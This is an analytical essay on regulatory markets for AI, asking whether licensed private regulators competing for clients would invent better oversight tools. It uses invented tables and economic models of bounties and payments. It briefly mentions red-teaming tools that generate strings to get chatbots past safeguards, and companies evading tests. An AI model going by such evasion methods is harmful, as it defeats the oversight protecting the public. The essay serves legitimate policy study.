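# Would Competing Private Regulators Invent Better Ways to Oversee AI?

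## What regulatory markets are and what counts as better oversight

In a regulatory market, a government decides what outcomes it wants from an industry, licenses private organisations to secure those outcomes, and requires every company in the industry to buy oversight from one of these organisations. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed such markets for artificial intelligence. They argue that governments cannot turn broad goals like safety or fairness into technical requirements quickly enough to keep up with AI, but that private firms might if they could profit from it.

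Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, gave investment in new regulatory technology as the reason to build regulatory markets, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, still call it a key reason. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as better oversight of AI. A new tool can lower the cost of checking a company, find faults that older tools miss, or do both. But the company pays for the tool, and the harm from a missed fault often falls on others, so the company and the public may well want different inventions.

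### Who pays, who licenses and who checks

A regulatory market has three parties. Targets are the companies that build AI or use it in their products. Private regulators are firms or non-profits that sell oversight to targets. The government requires each target to contract with a private regulator and decides which organizations may act as one.

The target pays a fee to its private regulator and can switch to another. To hold its licence, the private regulator must show the government that its methods achieve the required outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, or principles, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. The licence and the contract with the target together let the private regulator impose requirements on the target and collect fines. The government then checks the results. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking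 it might audit random samples of transactions from all the banks under one private regulator to see how much money laundering went undetected. A private regulator that fails such tests can lose its licence. They think this might make the government's job easier, since it would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Their fullest AI example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a system to find its faults. Developers would compare the licensed companies and choose one. A panel of experts would judge the companies applying for licenses, at first against the general principle that a company's work should justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to get closer to making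 a biological toxin. The panel would develop more specific requirements from that principle as it learned what good testing looks like.

Regulatory markets depend on the government requiring companies to hire a private regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of the scheme, assumes a government strong enough to keep any company from deploying advanced AI without one. If the government lacked that power, a company that disliked every available regulator could decline to hire any.

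### Where the idea came from

Hadfield worked out the scheme before applying it to AI. *Hadfield's Rules for a Flat World*, Jennejohn's notice of Hadfield's 2017 book, identifies "Markets for Rules" as a central idea of the book, with government moving to the "superregulation" of private rule-makers. *Superregulation*, a working paper by Hadfield from the same year, already presented these markets as a way to produce new regulatory methods and technologies.

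Hadfield (2019), in *More Markets, More Justice*, used a factory to explain how superregulation differs from ordinary outcome-based rules. Under ordinary rules, the government caps pollution and the factory works out how to stay under the cap. Under superregulation, the factory must buy that service from a licensed company, which must show that pollution stays under the cap across all the factories it regulates. One company might prescribe equipment and another procedures, and they might charge different prices. Hadfield considered legal services in the United Kingdom the clearest existing case, because the Legal Services Board's only job is to approve the bodies that regulate lawyers. But Hadfield found that parts of this system were not yet very competitive, because lawyers faced high barriers to switching regulator.

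The AI version appeared as a preprint in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield advised the company on policy. They rewrote it in 2023, arguing mainly that governments lack technical capacity and that industry standard-setters, who have it, lack a democratic mandate to settle questions such as what makes a hiring algorithm fair. They expanded that version into the 2026 article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. Both authors have ties to organizations with a stake in the proposal. Clark's employer would be regulated under the scheme, and Hadfield's curriculum vitae (2026) lists an advisory post at Fathom since 2025. Fathom has promoted the idea in the form of California's bill SB 813, as its *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* page describes.

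Much of what regulatory markets need does not exist yet. *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, from Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield once directed, describes an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts. They concluded that governments need clearer goals and more technical expertise, that the market needs licensing and insurance arrangements, and that somebody needs to run pilots.

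In *More Markets, More Justice*, Hadfield had providers of regulation competing on cost and quality. In both later papers on AI, they compete only on cost and efficiency, because the licence is supposed to guarantee quality, meaning how far a private regulator achieves public goals. Yet the same papers expect competition to spur methods that are "more effective and less costly". These two positions are somewhat at odds, because once every licensee meets the government's requirement, a private regulator that exceeds it has nothing extra to sell, unless some targets want more oversight than the law demands or the government raises the requirement.

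### Oversight technology, RegTech and SupTech

Oversight technology is any tool or method for finding, measuring or preventing harmful or unlawful conduct by a target. In Hadfield and Clark's examples, a bank's private regulator could build software that regularly audits a sample of the bank's transactions, along with the performance of its AI systems. A private regulator of self-driving cars could collect data from cars on the road and use machine learning to identify behaviour that raises the risk of accidents. For language models, the examples include red-teaming tools, such as models that generate apparently meaningless strings of characters that get a chatbot past its safeguards when added to a question. They also include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to behave badly less often, rather than to detect bad behaviour.

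Finance has used such tools for longer and calls them RegTech or SupTech, depending on who uses them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, draws this distinction in *The use of supervisory and regulatory technology by authorities and regulated institutions* (2020). RegTech is technology that regulated firms use to meet their obligations, and SupTech is technology that public supervisors use in their own work. A bank that installs software to compile its regulatory reports is using RegTech, and a central bank that uses software to scan those reports for signs of trouble is using SupTech.

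The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word SupTech in 2017 for a programme meant both to make supervision more effective and to lighten firms' compliance burden, according to *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025). Gambacorta and colleagues count 54 authorities with live tools in 2022 and 171 by 2024. Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, put the figure at 197, in 140 countries. An authority needs only one tool to be included in that count, which does not measure how much wrongdoing the tools catch. Gambacorta and colleagues also find that only a few authorities report that SupTech has become integral to their supervision.

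A private regulator's tools would fit neither term well, because it would do a supervisor's work but sell to the firms that now buy RegTech. Hadfield and Clark also see a difference in what the tools would do. Vendors in finance have mostly turned existing legal requirements into code and automated compliance procedures. A private regulator would start from an outcome, such as a tolerable accident rate, and devise the technical requirements itself.

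### Cheaper checks and better detection

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of improvement can differ. Suppose that companies have 1,000 AI systems in use and that 20 of them are unsafe. An overseer's detection rate is the share of real faults it finds, and a false alarm is a case it wrongly flags as a fault. Tool A is the current method, and Tools B and C are rival inventions.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
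|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems found, of 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Unsafe systems missed | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms, among 980 safe systems | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Cost per system | $5,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $5 million | $2 million | $8 million |

A target with one system to check would pay $2,000 for Tool B or $8,000 for Tool C. B raises a false alarm on about 3% of safe systems and catches 50% of unsafe ones, while C raises a false alarm on about 10% and catches 80%. Most targets would choose B. A careful company might pay more for C's higher detection rate, since it would rather hear of a fault from its regulator than from a court. But a company that expects others to bear most of the harm has no such reason, and might even prefer B's lower detection rate.

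The public's choice depends on how much harm the faults would do. Moving from B to C costs $6 million more and finds six more unsafe systems, or $1 million for each. C is worth the money if an unsafe system left in use does more than $1 million of harm. C also produces 70 more false alarms than B, and if each costs $20,000 to clear up, the break-even point rises to about $1.23 million. C would probably be a waste for a faulty photo-tagging system, but it would be cheap for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

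Tool B is still an improvement on Tool A. It finds just as many unsafe systems, wrongly flags 70 fewer safe ones and saves $3 million, which could pay for more checks. A second pass of B over the 960 systems it had not flagged would cost $1.92 million. If that pass had an even chance of catching each remaining fault, it would find about five more, bringing the total to 15 of 20 for $3.92 million, which is nearly C's detection rate at half of C's cost. But if B missed those faults because it cannot detect their type, a second pass would find nothing, and only a different tool would help.

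But nobody in the example has to spend the savings this way, and the targets keep them unless the government requires a higher detection rate. If a licence requires a rate of 50%, all three tools qualify and B takes the market. If it requires 75%, a single pass of B no longer qualifies, and C's inventor has customers. So the direction of invention would depend heavily on what rate the government required and whether it could tell who had met it.

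That second condition is harder to meet than it looks in the table, because a real government would not know that there were 20 unsafe systems. If it audited a random sample of 100, it would find two unsafe systems on average, far too few to distinguish a tool that finds half of the faults from one that finds four-fifths. A government could do better by planting faults itself, and Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar, adversarial stress tests of a private regulator's procedures. But targets can compare private regulators' prices without any such tests.

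### What the claim needs

The claim that competition among private regulators would produce better oversight technology has three parts, and each could fail while the others held.

To count as an improvement, private regulators would have to invent more than a public body that buys technology as well as writing rules. Wellington and Resch describe one such case, in which a central bank in the Middle East kept its supervisory role and had Abhi, a Pakistani financial technology company, design an AI system to read and sort consumer complaints.

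The inventions would also have to improve detection, or save money that someone then spent on improving it. A market could produce many profitable inventions like Tool B and still leave ten unsafe systems in use.

Finally, competition among the regulators would have to cause the improvement. A law that forces companies to buy oversight creates demand, which can attract inventors by itself. Compliance software, or RegTech, took off after the 2008 financial crisis because governments gave banks many new reporting and compliance duties. Vendors supplied the software while public authorities continued to regulate. If a single private regulator with guaranteed customers or a public regulator with a larger budget would have built the same tools, then competition for customers was not what produced them.

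## The argument that competition would produce new oversight methods

Companies put far more money and talent into building AI than anyone puts into overseeing it. Clark and Hadfield started from this imbalance in 2019, noting that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. In 2026, Hadfield and Clark cited a Georgetown University estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. They doubt public money can close the gap and want to give private investors a reason to do so.

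They worry about the gap partly because companies can also spend money on defeating oversight. Their example is carmakers' software that recognised an emissions test and adjusted the car to pass it. An agency with a small budget will tend to miss this kind of evasion.

### From a legal duty to an invention

Hadfield and Clark argue that the law would create demand for private regulators by requiring companies to buy their services. Some companies already buy outside checks voluntarily. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, had Armilla AI evaluate its customer service tool for robustness and bias. A legal requirement would extend this demand to companies that would never volunteer, and would give private regulators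 a steadier income to invest.

Competition is then supposed to keep private regulators inventing. Clark and Hadfield contrast them with private standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, which compete to have an industry adopt their standard and can stagnate once they win. In a regulatory market, competition would never end because companies could always switch regulators, and fear of losing market share would prompt continual investment. But a private regulator can keep a client either by inventing something or by being lenient, and fear of losing market share encourages both. Which it chooses will depend largely on whether the government can tell the two apart.

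The prospect of profit is also meant to draw experts into regulation. Many experts on AI's dangers work at the companies that build it, and Clark and Hadfield hope some will leave to form start-ups. They imagine OpenAI's safety and policy team becoming a private regulator, showing governments that its tools work and selling them to AI companies. Venture capitalists could invest in several such firms at once. Hadfield and Clark expect today's non-profit testing groups either to raise much more philanthropic money or to become companies and seek investment.

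It isn't clear that this would happen. *Both eyes open* raises the possibility that existing institutions would divide the market among themselves instead. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a version of regulatory markets that companies could choose to join. He does expect some of the private regulators' staff to come from frontier AI companies, but they may still have a financial stake in their former employers. Ball suggests that the law could make them sell it, keep recent industry employees off private regulators' boards, or cap the share of staff with industry experience. Such rules would protect independence but also discourage or exclude some of the engineers the argument depends on.

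A market would also try many methods at once. Hadfield and Clark think that engineers who have built self-driving cars may know best how to check them, and that people inside medical device companies are the first to see where AI has outgrown the existing rules. A regulator used to human clinical trials, for example, may not know what to do with simulated data. Companies and officials sometimes prefer not to notice such problems, whereas an entrepreneur could make money by solving them. This seems right, because nobody knows yet which ways of checking AI systems will work, and trying several is useful even if most fail. But somebody has to find out which ones failed, and companies choosing a regulator have no particular reason to do so.

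The last premise is that the public sector could not do the same. Hadfield and Clark write that innovation of this kind "is just not what the public sector is good at". They argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to innovate, and that governments are not designed to take the necessary risks. They cite mainly Hadfield's 2017 book for this.

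Hadfield and Clark's own survey of AI rules includes an example that complicates their argument. China's national standards body turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into concrete tests. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these tests will affect the quality and cost of AI systems, and counting refusals is a simple method. Still, a public body quickly wrote usable technical requirements, something they say Western governments cannot do. Their argument also depends on markets being better than public bodies at inventing oversight tools, and this example doesn't show whether they are.

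### What private regulators would compete on

The passage describing how private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on quality, has barely changed from the 2019 paper through Hadfield and Clark's 2023 version to the 2026 article. There is good reason to rule out competition on quality, since many targets would choose less strict oversight if they could. But doing so also removes the ordinary commercial reward for regulators that do better than the licence requires.

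The 2019 paper's main example, commercial drones, shows what competing on efficiency would involve. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition model mistake a picture of a panda for a gibbon, and an attacker might fool a drone in a similar way. Training the model on altered pictures makes it harder to fool, but this training is expensive and can make the drone worse at its ordinary work. Clark and Hadfield expect private regulators to compete by making the training cheaper and reducing the loss of performance. A drone company would pay for either improvement, but neither would help anyone find the drones that an attacker can still fool.

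Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators will learn to defend against a wider range of attacks. They saw that this might need a separate reward and suggested two. Government reports could publicise which private regulators did best, which would win them clients if consumers cared about safety. Or the government could give the best performer exclusive access to a share of the market for a period, rather like a patent. Their 2026 article replaced the drone example with red-teaming and left out both suggestions, although these were their only direct rewards for beating the requirement.

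### How better detection could still pay

The government could reward better detection most directly by raising the required outcome, so that private regulators with weaker methods must improve or leave. It would have to know what is achievable, measure who has achieved it, and resist lobbying from regulated AI companies facing higher fees. Competition would help it learn what is achievable, because it could compare the results of several private regulators instead of relying on one.

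But a private regulator that invents a better oversight method can't be sure of a reward. If only one firm could meet a new requirement, imposing it would give that firm the whole market and end the competition. A sensible government would probably wait until a second firm could meet it, and by then the inventor would have lost much of its lead. A private regulator that foresaw this might not invest in new methods. The government might solve this problem by giving the inventor exclusive access to only part of the market, which would reward it while allowing its rivals to survive.

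Lower costs could also improve detection, because cheaper checks allow more of them. Thorough investigations of AI can be expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the non-profit METR used $400,000 in tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models, and OpenAI paid for these. If a tool could do the same work for $40,000, ten such investigations would cost as much as this one did. But a private regulator could save even more by not investigating at all, and either saving would let it charge its targets less. The government would therefore need to check that private regulators had become cheaper without doing less, and then require more checks.

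Private regulators might also expose one another's failures. Hadfield and Clark suggest that they would watch for competitors who cheated on outcomes to win business. They would then have a use for better detection tools, which could find what a rival had missed. This could work fairly well for a public chatbot, which anyone can test, but it would work badly for a bank's transactions or a company's hiring software, which a rival could not see without permission.

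A rival regulator would need a reason to look for faults, even in a public chatbot. Exposing one would embarrass a company the rival might hope to win as a client, and that company might move to a third regulator anyway. The government could reward exposure with a bounty or by transferring clients to whoever found the fault. The 2019 paper also suggests that private regulators enter contests that test their defences, which would let the government compare them directly. In either case, officials would have to judge the evidence and be willing to suspend a licence.

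Finally, a better method could open more markets to a private regulator. Clark and Hadfield expect a regulator to start with a narrow licence, perhaps for one type of model in commercial drones, and then develop methods that earn it a wider one. It could also seek licences in more countries. The reward would be access to clients, so targets would not have to value detection for its own sake. But this incentive depends on some governments setting demanding requirements and testing for themselves whether a method meets them. Clark and Hadfield concede that governments may free-ride on each other's oversight and so provide too little overall. If every country accepted the licences of the least demanding one, a better method would open no new markets.

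### Red-teaming for biological weapons

In Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example, the panel that licenses red-teaming companies must have "high confidence" that a model can withstand "state-of-the-art" attacks, and it decides what both phrases mean. The panel could therefore raise the requirement without new legislation. If one company discovered a stronger attack, the panel could expect every licensee to test for it, and companies that couldn't would lose their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect the panel to evaluate licensees fairly often at first, which would help it apply a new requirement quickly.

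Until the panel required the stronger attack, though, using it would put a red-teaming company at a commercial disadvantage. Its clients would have to fix the extra faults the attack found while their competitors released their own models. A developer choosing among licensed companies might well prefer one that used last year's attacks. A red-teaming company would therefore invest in better attacks mainly if it expected the panel to require them soon.

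The panel would also struggle to measure detection. Hadfield and Clark say it would focus on outcomes, but the desired outcome here is that nobody uses a model to help make a biological weapon. Years without an attack might mean the testing was excellent, or only that nobody had tried. "High confidence" is a judgement about methods, and a panel could base it on a report's length or its authors' reputation.

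Having several companies would let the panel do better. Suppose two companies test the same model separately. One finds 12 ways past its safeguards, the other finds 15, and nine appear on both lists. The second company found nine of the first company's 12, or 75%. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are 75% of the total, so the total is about 20. The first company therefore found about 60% of them. Together they found 18 and probably missed two. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

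If both companies use the same published techniques, they would find and miss the same faults, and the panel would overestimate their detection rates. The estimate also requires two tests of one model, while the scheme only obliges a developer to hire one company. The government would have to order and fund the second test, known as a back-check, and then reward the company with the higher rate. A company could then profit from finding more faults, but Hadfield and Clark's example includes neither the back-check nor the reward.

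### Seven regulators of facial recognition

In their other detailed example, governments want facial recognition to work about equally well for different demographic groups. Seven private regulators offer three methods of checking this, and each country licenses the regulators it trusts.

| Method | Private regulators | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit whether the training data represent all groups | 1, 2 and 3 | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
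| Run statistical tests on samples of the system in use | 4, 5 and 6 | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| Ask panels of people, like juries, to judge test cases | 7 | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Countries A and B, while one that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. A company that hires Regulator 7 must either stay out of Country B or also hire Regulator 6. Hadfield and Clark mainly want to show how companies could sell across borders without every government agreeing on the same rules.

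The example contains a reward for better methods. Country C refuses to license Regulators 1, 2 and 3 because it doubts that checking the training data is enough. If it is right, the regulators that test the system in use have gained a market because their method is better. This is probably the most promising part of the argument, because a company that wants to sell in Country C will pay for the stronger check even if it doesn't care about fairness.

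However, a government grants licences based on its confidence in a method, which may not match the method's detection rate. Country B rejects juries because it distrusts qualitative judgement, but juries might catch unfair treatment that a statistical test misses. The reward also stops once a firm has its licences. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 can all sell in all three countries. If Regulator 5 learned to detect an error that the other two missed, it would gain access to no new country and might lose clients who preferred not to hear about the error. Companies would choose among these three on price. In Country A, where all seven regulators have licences, a company selling only there could pick the cheapest.

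To find out which method detects the most problems, governments would need results from different methods applied to the same system. Most companies in the example hire only one private regulator, so they produce no such comparison. One company hires both Regulator 6 and Regulator 7, and Hadfield and Clark observe that Country B could use data from Regulator 7's work to learn whether juries meet its goals after all. To get this evidence regularly, governments would have to require some companies to be checked by two methods.

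### Limits that Hadfield and Clark accept

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the competition could easily fail. A private regulator needs several clients, and there must be several private regulators, so an industry with two or three companies cannot support the market. Their figure of 1,000 companies would give each private regulator at least 100 clients, but frontier AI has far fewer companies. If six developers shared three red-teaming companies, each red-teaming company would have two clients on average, and losing one could halve its income. It would then find it hard to give a client bad news. Selling their services in many countries would help private regulators only if it brought in more developers, since the same few developers sell their models around the world.

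One private regulator might also win too much of the market, several might collude, or switching might cost too much. To make switching easier, Clark and Hadfield suggested that when a client leaves, its old regulator should give the new one the test sets and results for that client. But this would also give a rival part of what the first regulator had invented. They also want private regulators to keep some tests secret from clients, and secret tests lose value as more firms hold them. The handover rule could therefore give private regulators less reason to invent new methods, even though it strengthens competition.

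Clark and Hadfield also worry about capture, in which private regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. In their 2019 paper, they warn that without strong government oversight, private regulators "may only 'compete' by lowering their standards", and they cite credit rating agencies as a case where this happened. They also describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing staff certify much of their own company's work before the two 737 MAX crashes. A government investigation in 2015 had found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for manufacturers but reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Clark and Hadfield imagine an independent safety start-up that would have had good reason to examine the faulty software because it would not take orders from Boeing's managers. But Boeing would still have been one of the start-up's very few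 possible customers.

To prevent capture, Hadfield and Clark want the government to oversee private regulators, with a real threat of revoking their licences. Fees from regulated companies would cover part of the cost of regulation, but the government overseer would still need public funding and its own technical experts. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets might make it easier to recruit these experts but would not solve the problem. This weakens their case against the public sector, because a government that cannot hire people who understand AI will also struggle to judge whether a private regulator's new tool works. Perhaps the best defence of the scheme is that judging tools may take fewer people than inventing them, but those people would need to be nearly as skilled.

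### Critics

Much of the published criticism concerns who chooses and pays the overseers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that overseers selected and paid by developers have a financial incentive that might conflict with high safety standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Critics often call the danger a "race to the bottom", and Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discuss it under that name in *Scaling Laws*. Hadfield and Clark have replied in writing that the government sets the bottom and can revoke the licence of anyone who goes below it. This answers the objection where the government can measure the outcome, as with road accidents, but it is a much weaker answer for biological weapons, because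 a private regulator could fall well below the requirement before anyone noticed.

Anton Leicht supports private governance in general but worries that it could erode the government's expertise. Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the government would still need to be able to step in before a company released a truly dangerous system. It would therefore need much the same skills as the private regulators, but politicians might let those skills decline once the everyday work was outsourced. Leicht also expects governments to demand expensive security from anyone who handles a frontier model's secrets. That would favour established private regulators and keep new ones out, leaving fewer firms to try new methods.

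Ball's version and the one in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also drop the requirement that AI companies buy a private regulator's services. Companies would opt in to gain legal protection and a mark the public could trust. Because they could choose to have no private regulator, a strict one might lead them to forgo the protection and risk lawsuits. The mark could reward quality if customers learned to tell demanding regulators from lenient ones. But if the law gave the same protection whichever regulator a company chose, the company would have little reason to pay for a demanding one.

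AI Frontiers instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would directly reward insurers for detecting faults because their own money would be at risk. An insurer that missed a fault would pay for the harm, and one with a better tool could avoid bad risks or charge more for them. However, this incentive would not extend to harm above the policy limit, and a biological attack could cause far more harm than any insurer would agree to cover.

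## Economic models of what a private overseer invests in

A private regulator can spend money on finding more faults or on doing the same checks more cheaply. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study a similar choice by private contractors, and ask when a government should hire them to run services such as prisons, schools or hospitals rather than run those services itself. Their model gives some support to the hope that private regulators would invent better methods, but it also predicts that they would cut costs too far.

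### Why contractors both improve and damage quality

A prison contract can fix the number of meals a day and the hours of training for guards. It is much harder to specify when a guard may use force or how good the guard's judgement must be. Hart and colleagues assume that every contract has gaps like these. They point out that if a contract had no gaps, it would not matter who ran the service, because the government could set the same terms for a company as for its own staff.

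The manager of the service can put effort into two kinds of innovation. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Effort i on improving quality produces a gain of q(i), net of the cost of providing the improvement. Each unit of effort costs 1, and c′, b′ and q′ are the rates at which c, b and q rise with effort. The public is best served if the manager increases e until the extra saving minus the extra damage, c′ − b′, falls to 1, and increases i until the extra gain, q′, falls to 1.

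A private contractor that controls a prison can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage, so it keeps cutting until another unit of effort, which costs it 1, saves only 1. To profit from better quality, it must persuade the government to pay, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops working on quality when another unit of effort would still be worth 2 to the public.

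A public employee needs the government's permission for either kind of change. The government would consider the damage from a cost cut, so the employee has to consider it too. But the employee has less bargaining power, because the government can adopt an idea and hire somebody else to carry it out. In Hart and colleagues' model, the employee gets half of λ, the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if the employee left.

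The table gives the resulting conditions and an invented example in which c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = e, q(i) = 4√i and λ = ½.

| | Best for the public | Private contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for effort on costs | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | c′(e) = 1 | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 |
| Condition for effort on quality | q′(i) = 1 | ½q′(i) = 1 | (λ/2)q′(i) = 1 |
| Effort on costs | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
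| Effort on quality | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Money saved | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Quality lost through cost-cutting | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Quality gained | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total benefit, after the cost of effort | 6 | 3 | 3.03 |

The contractor puts four times as much effort into quality as the employee does and achieves twice the gain. This supports Hadfield and Clark's argument that engineers in government would lack the incentive to innovate. But the contractor's cost-cutting returns quality to where it started, while the employee's service ends up better by 1.84. The two arrangements produce almost the same total benefit only because the contractor saves so much money. Other numbers would produce a larger difference. More generally, Hart and colleagues show that the contractor always has lower costs, but its quality may be higher or lower.

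One of their examples is a detention centre in New Jersey that ESMOR, a private company, ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract partly by assuming lower wages than a competitor. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but still let ESMOR hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A private regulator could save money in a similar way by replacing experienced testers with novices who still completed every test its licence required.

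Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. They acknowledge that real cost-cutting could break this assumption, and with AI it easily might. Skipping a few thousand dollars' worth of tests could leave a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people use.

They also assume that public employees are easier to replace than private owners. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to their paper, disputes this. It traces public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control over the service, which leads governments to be softer about their budgets. If that is right, a government might get more invention from a public testing body by giving it more control over its own work and a budget it had to stay within.

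### When the government cannot see the detection rate

A private regulator's quality is mostly its detection rate. It could save money by running fewer tests or reusing last year's attacks, which would lower that rate without necessarily breaking the terms of its licence.

A private regulator is in a worse position than the prison contractor in two ways. First, in Hart and colleagues' model, the government will pay for an improvement because it can see how good the service is, even though it could not prove it in court. A government that cannot see a regulator's detection rate cannot negotiate a payment for improving it. Second, the regulator's customer is the target it regulates, which may gain much less than the public does when the regulator finds more faults.

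Suppose the target receives a share s of the public's benefit from better detection and splits it equally with its regulator. The private regulator then puts effort into quality until (s/2)q′(i) = 1, while a public employee still does so until (λ/2)q′(i) = 1. So the private regulator has the stronger reason to improve detection only if s is greater than λ. If s is ¼ in the example above, the private regulator's quality gain falls from 4 to 1, which is half the public employee's gain, while its cost-cutting still does damage worth 4.

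The size of s depends on who suffers from a fault. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the model's developer to invest more in safety. A private regulator could probably sell better detection to such customers. But s would be close to zero for a fault that helps somebody make a weapon, and it could be negative if finding the fault delays a profitable release.

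Letting AI companies choose their regulators would not necessarily help. Hart and colleagues find that competition gives private suppliers exactly the right incentives when consumers buy for themselves and can judge quality. But they think prisoners should not choose their prisons, because prisons would attract them by tolerating gangs and drugs, and perhaps by making escape easy. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, many of which do want to know about their faults. However, a company that doesn't want to know would choose a regulator that overlooks them, much as a prisoner would choose a lax prison.

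Hart and colleagues consider it more plausible to let judges choose, although judges have their own preferences about how harsh prisons should be. In a regulatory market, the government would instead assign regulators to targets, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Weapons procurement is a more favourable comparison for private regulators. A government can require a weapon to meet precise performance standards and then test it, so a manufacturer has less room to cut costs at the expense of quality. Invention also matters a great deal in weapons, and Hart and colleagues conclude that private suppliers do better here. In the hypothetical example, if cost-cutting did no damage, the contractor's total benefit would rise to 7, twice the public employee's 3.5. Private regulators would be closer to this case if the government could reliably test how often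 they detect faults, perhaps by planting some for them to find.

### Bounties and vigilant payments

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University built a model of regulatory markets. In *Both eyes open*, they ask how a government should pay private regulators when it cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

Each private regulator first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. They race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but may cause a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down, to half the speed of a safe company in the main version of the model. Each company is either always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if its regulator is high-quality. A high-quality regulator can change the behaviour of only the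 last type.

A high-quality regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 on each company it regulates, because better tools and staff cost more than it can recover in fees. A low-quality regulator catches none and breaks even. The government can spend 1.2 per company on either bounties or what Bova and colleagues call vigilant payments. It pays a bounty when a regulator catches an unsafe company. It gives a vigilant payment to every regulator but takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns per company.

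| How companies behave | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilant: high-quality | Vigilant: low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under bounties, a high-quality regulator's clients all become safe, so it catches nobody and earns −1. A low-quality regulator has unsafe clients but cannot catch them, so it earns 0. Regulators therefore choose low quality. A bounty of 12 or 120 would not change that choice, because no regulator would collect it. With vigilant payments, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment and earns −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. The low-quality regulator misses its unsafe clients, loses the payment and earns 0.

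Vigilant payments work less well in the other two rows. If companies would be safe anyway, a low-quality regulator collects 1.2 for doing nothing. If they would be unsafe anyway, even a high-quality regulator usually loses its payment, because the chance of catching both unsafe companies in a race is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Bova and colleagues also simulate regulators and companies that imitate their more successful peers. Vigilant payments produce many high-quality regulators, but some become complacent once companies are behaving safely, and unsafe behaviour then returns.

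The size of payment that a government needs depends on how good the cheap method already is. Write r_h and r_l for the two types' profits before the payment, g for the payment and p_l for the low-quality regulator's detection rate. When companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator, a low-quality one keeps its payment with probability p_l². High quality is more profitable if

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

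Moving the terms in g to one side gives g(1 − p_l²) > r_l − r_h, and so

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

If the low-quality regulator catches no unsafe companies, the threshold is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. If it catches 50% of them, the threshold rises to 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A payment of 1.2 then leaves the high-quality regulator with 0.2 and the low-quality one with 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, so regulators choose low quality again. A payment of 1.2 is no longer enough once the low-quality regulator catches about 41% of unsafe companies.

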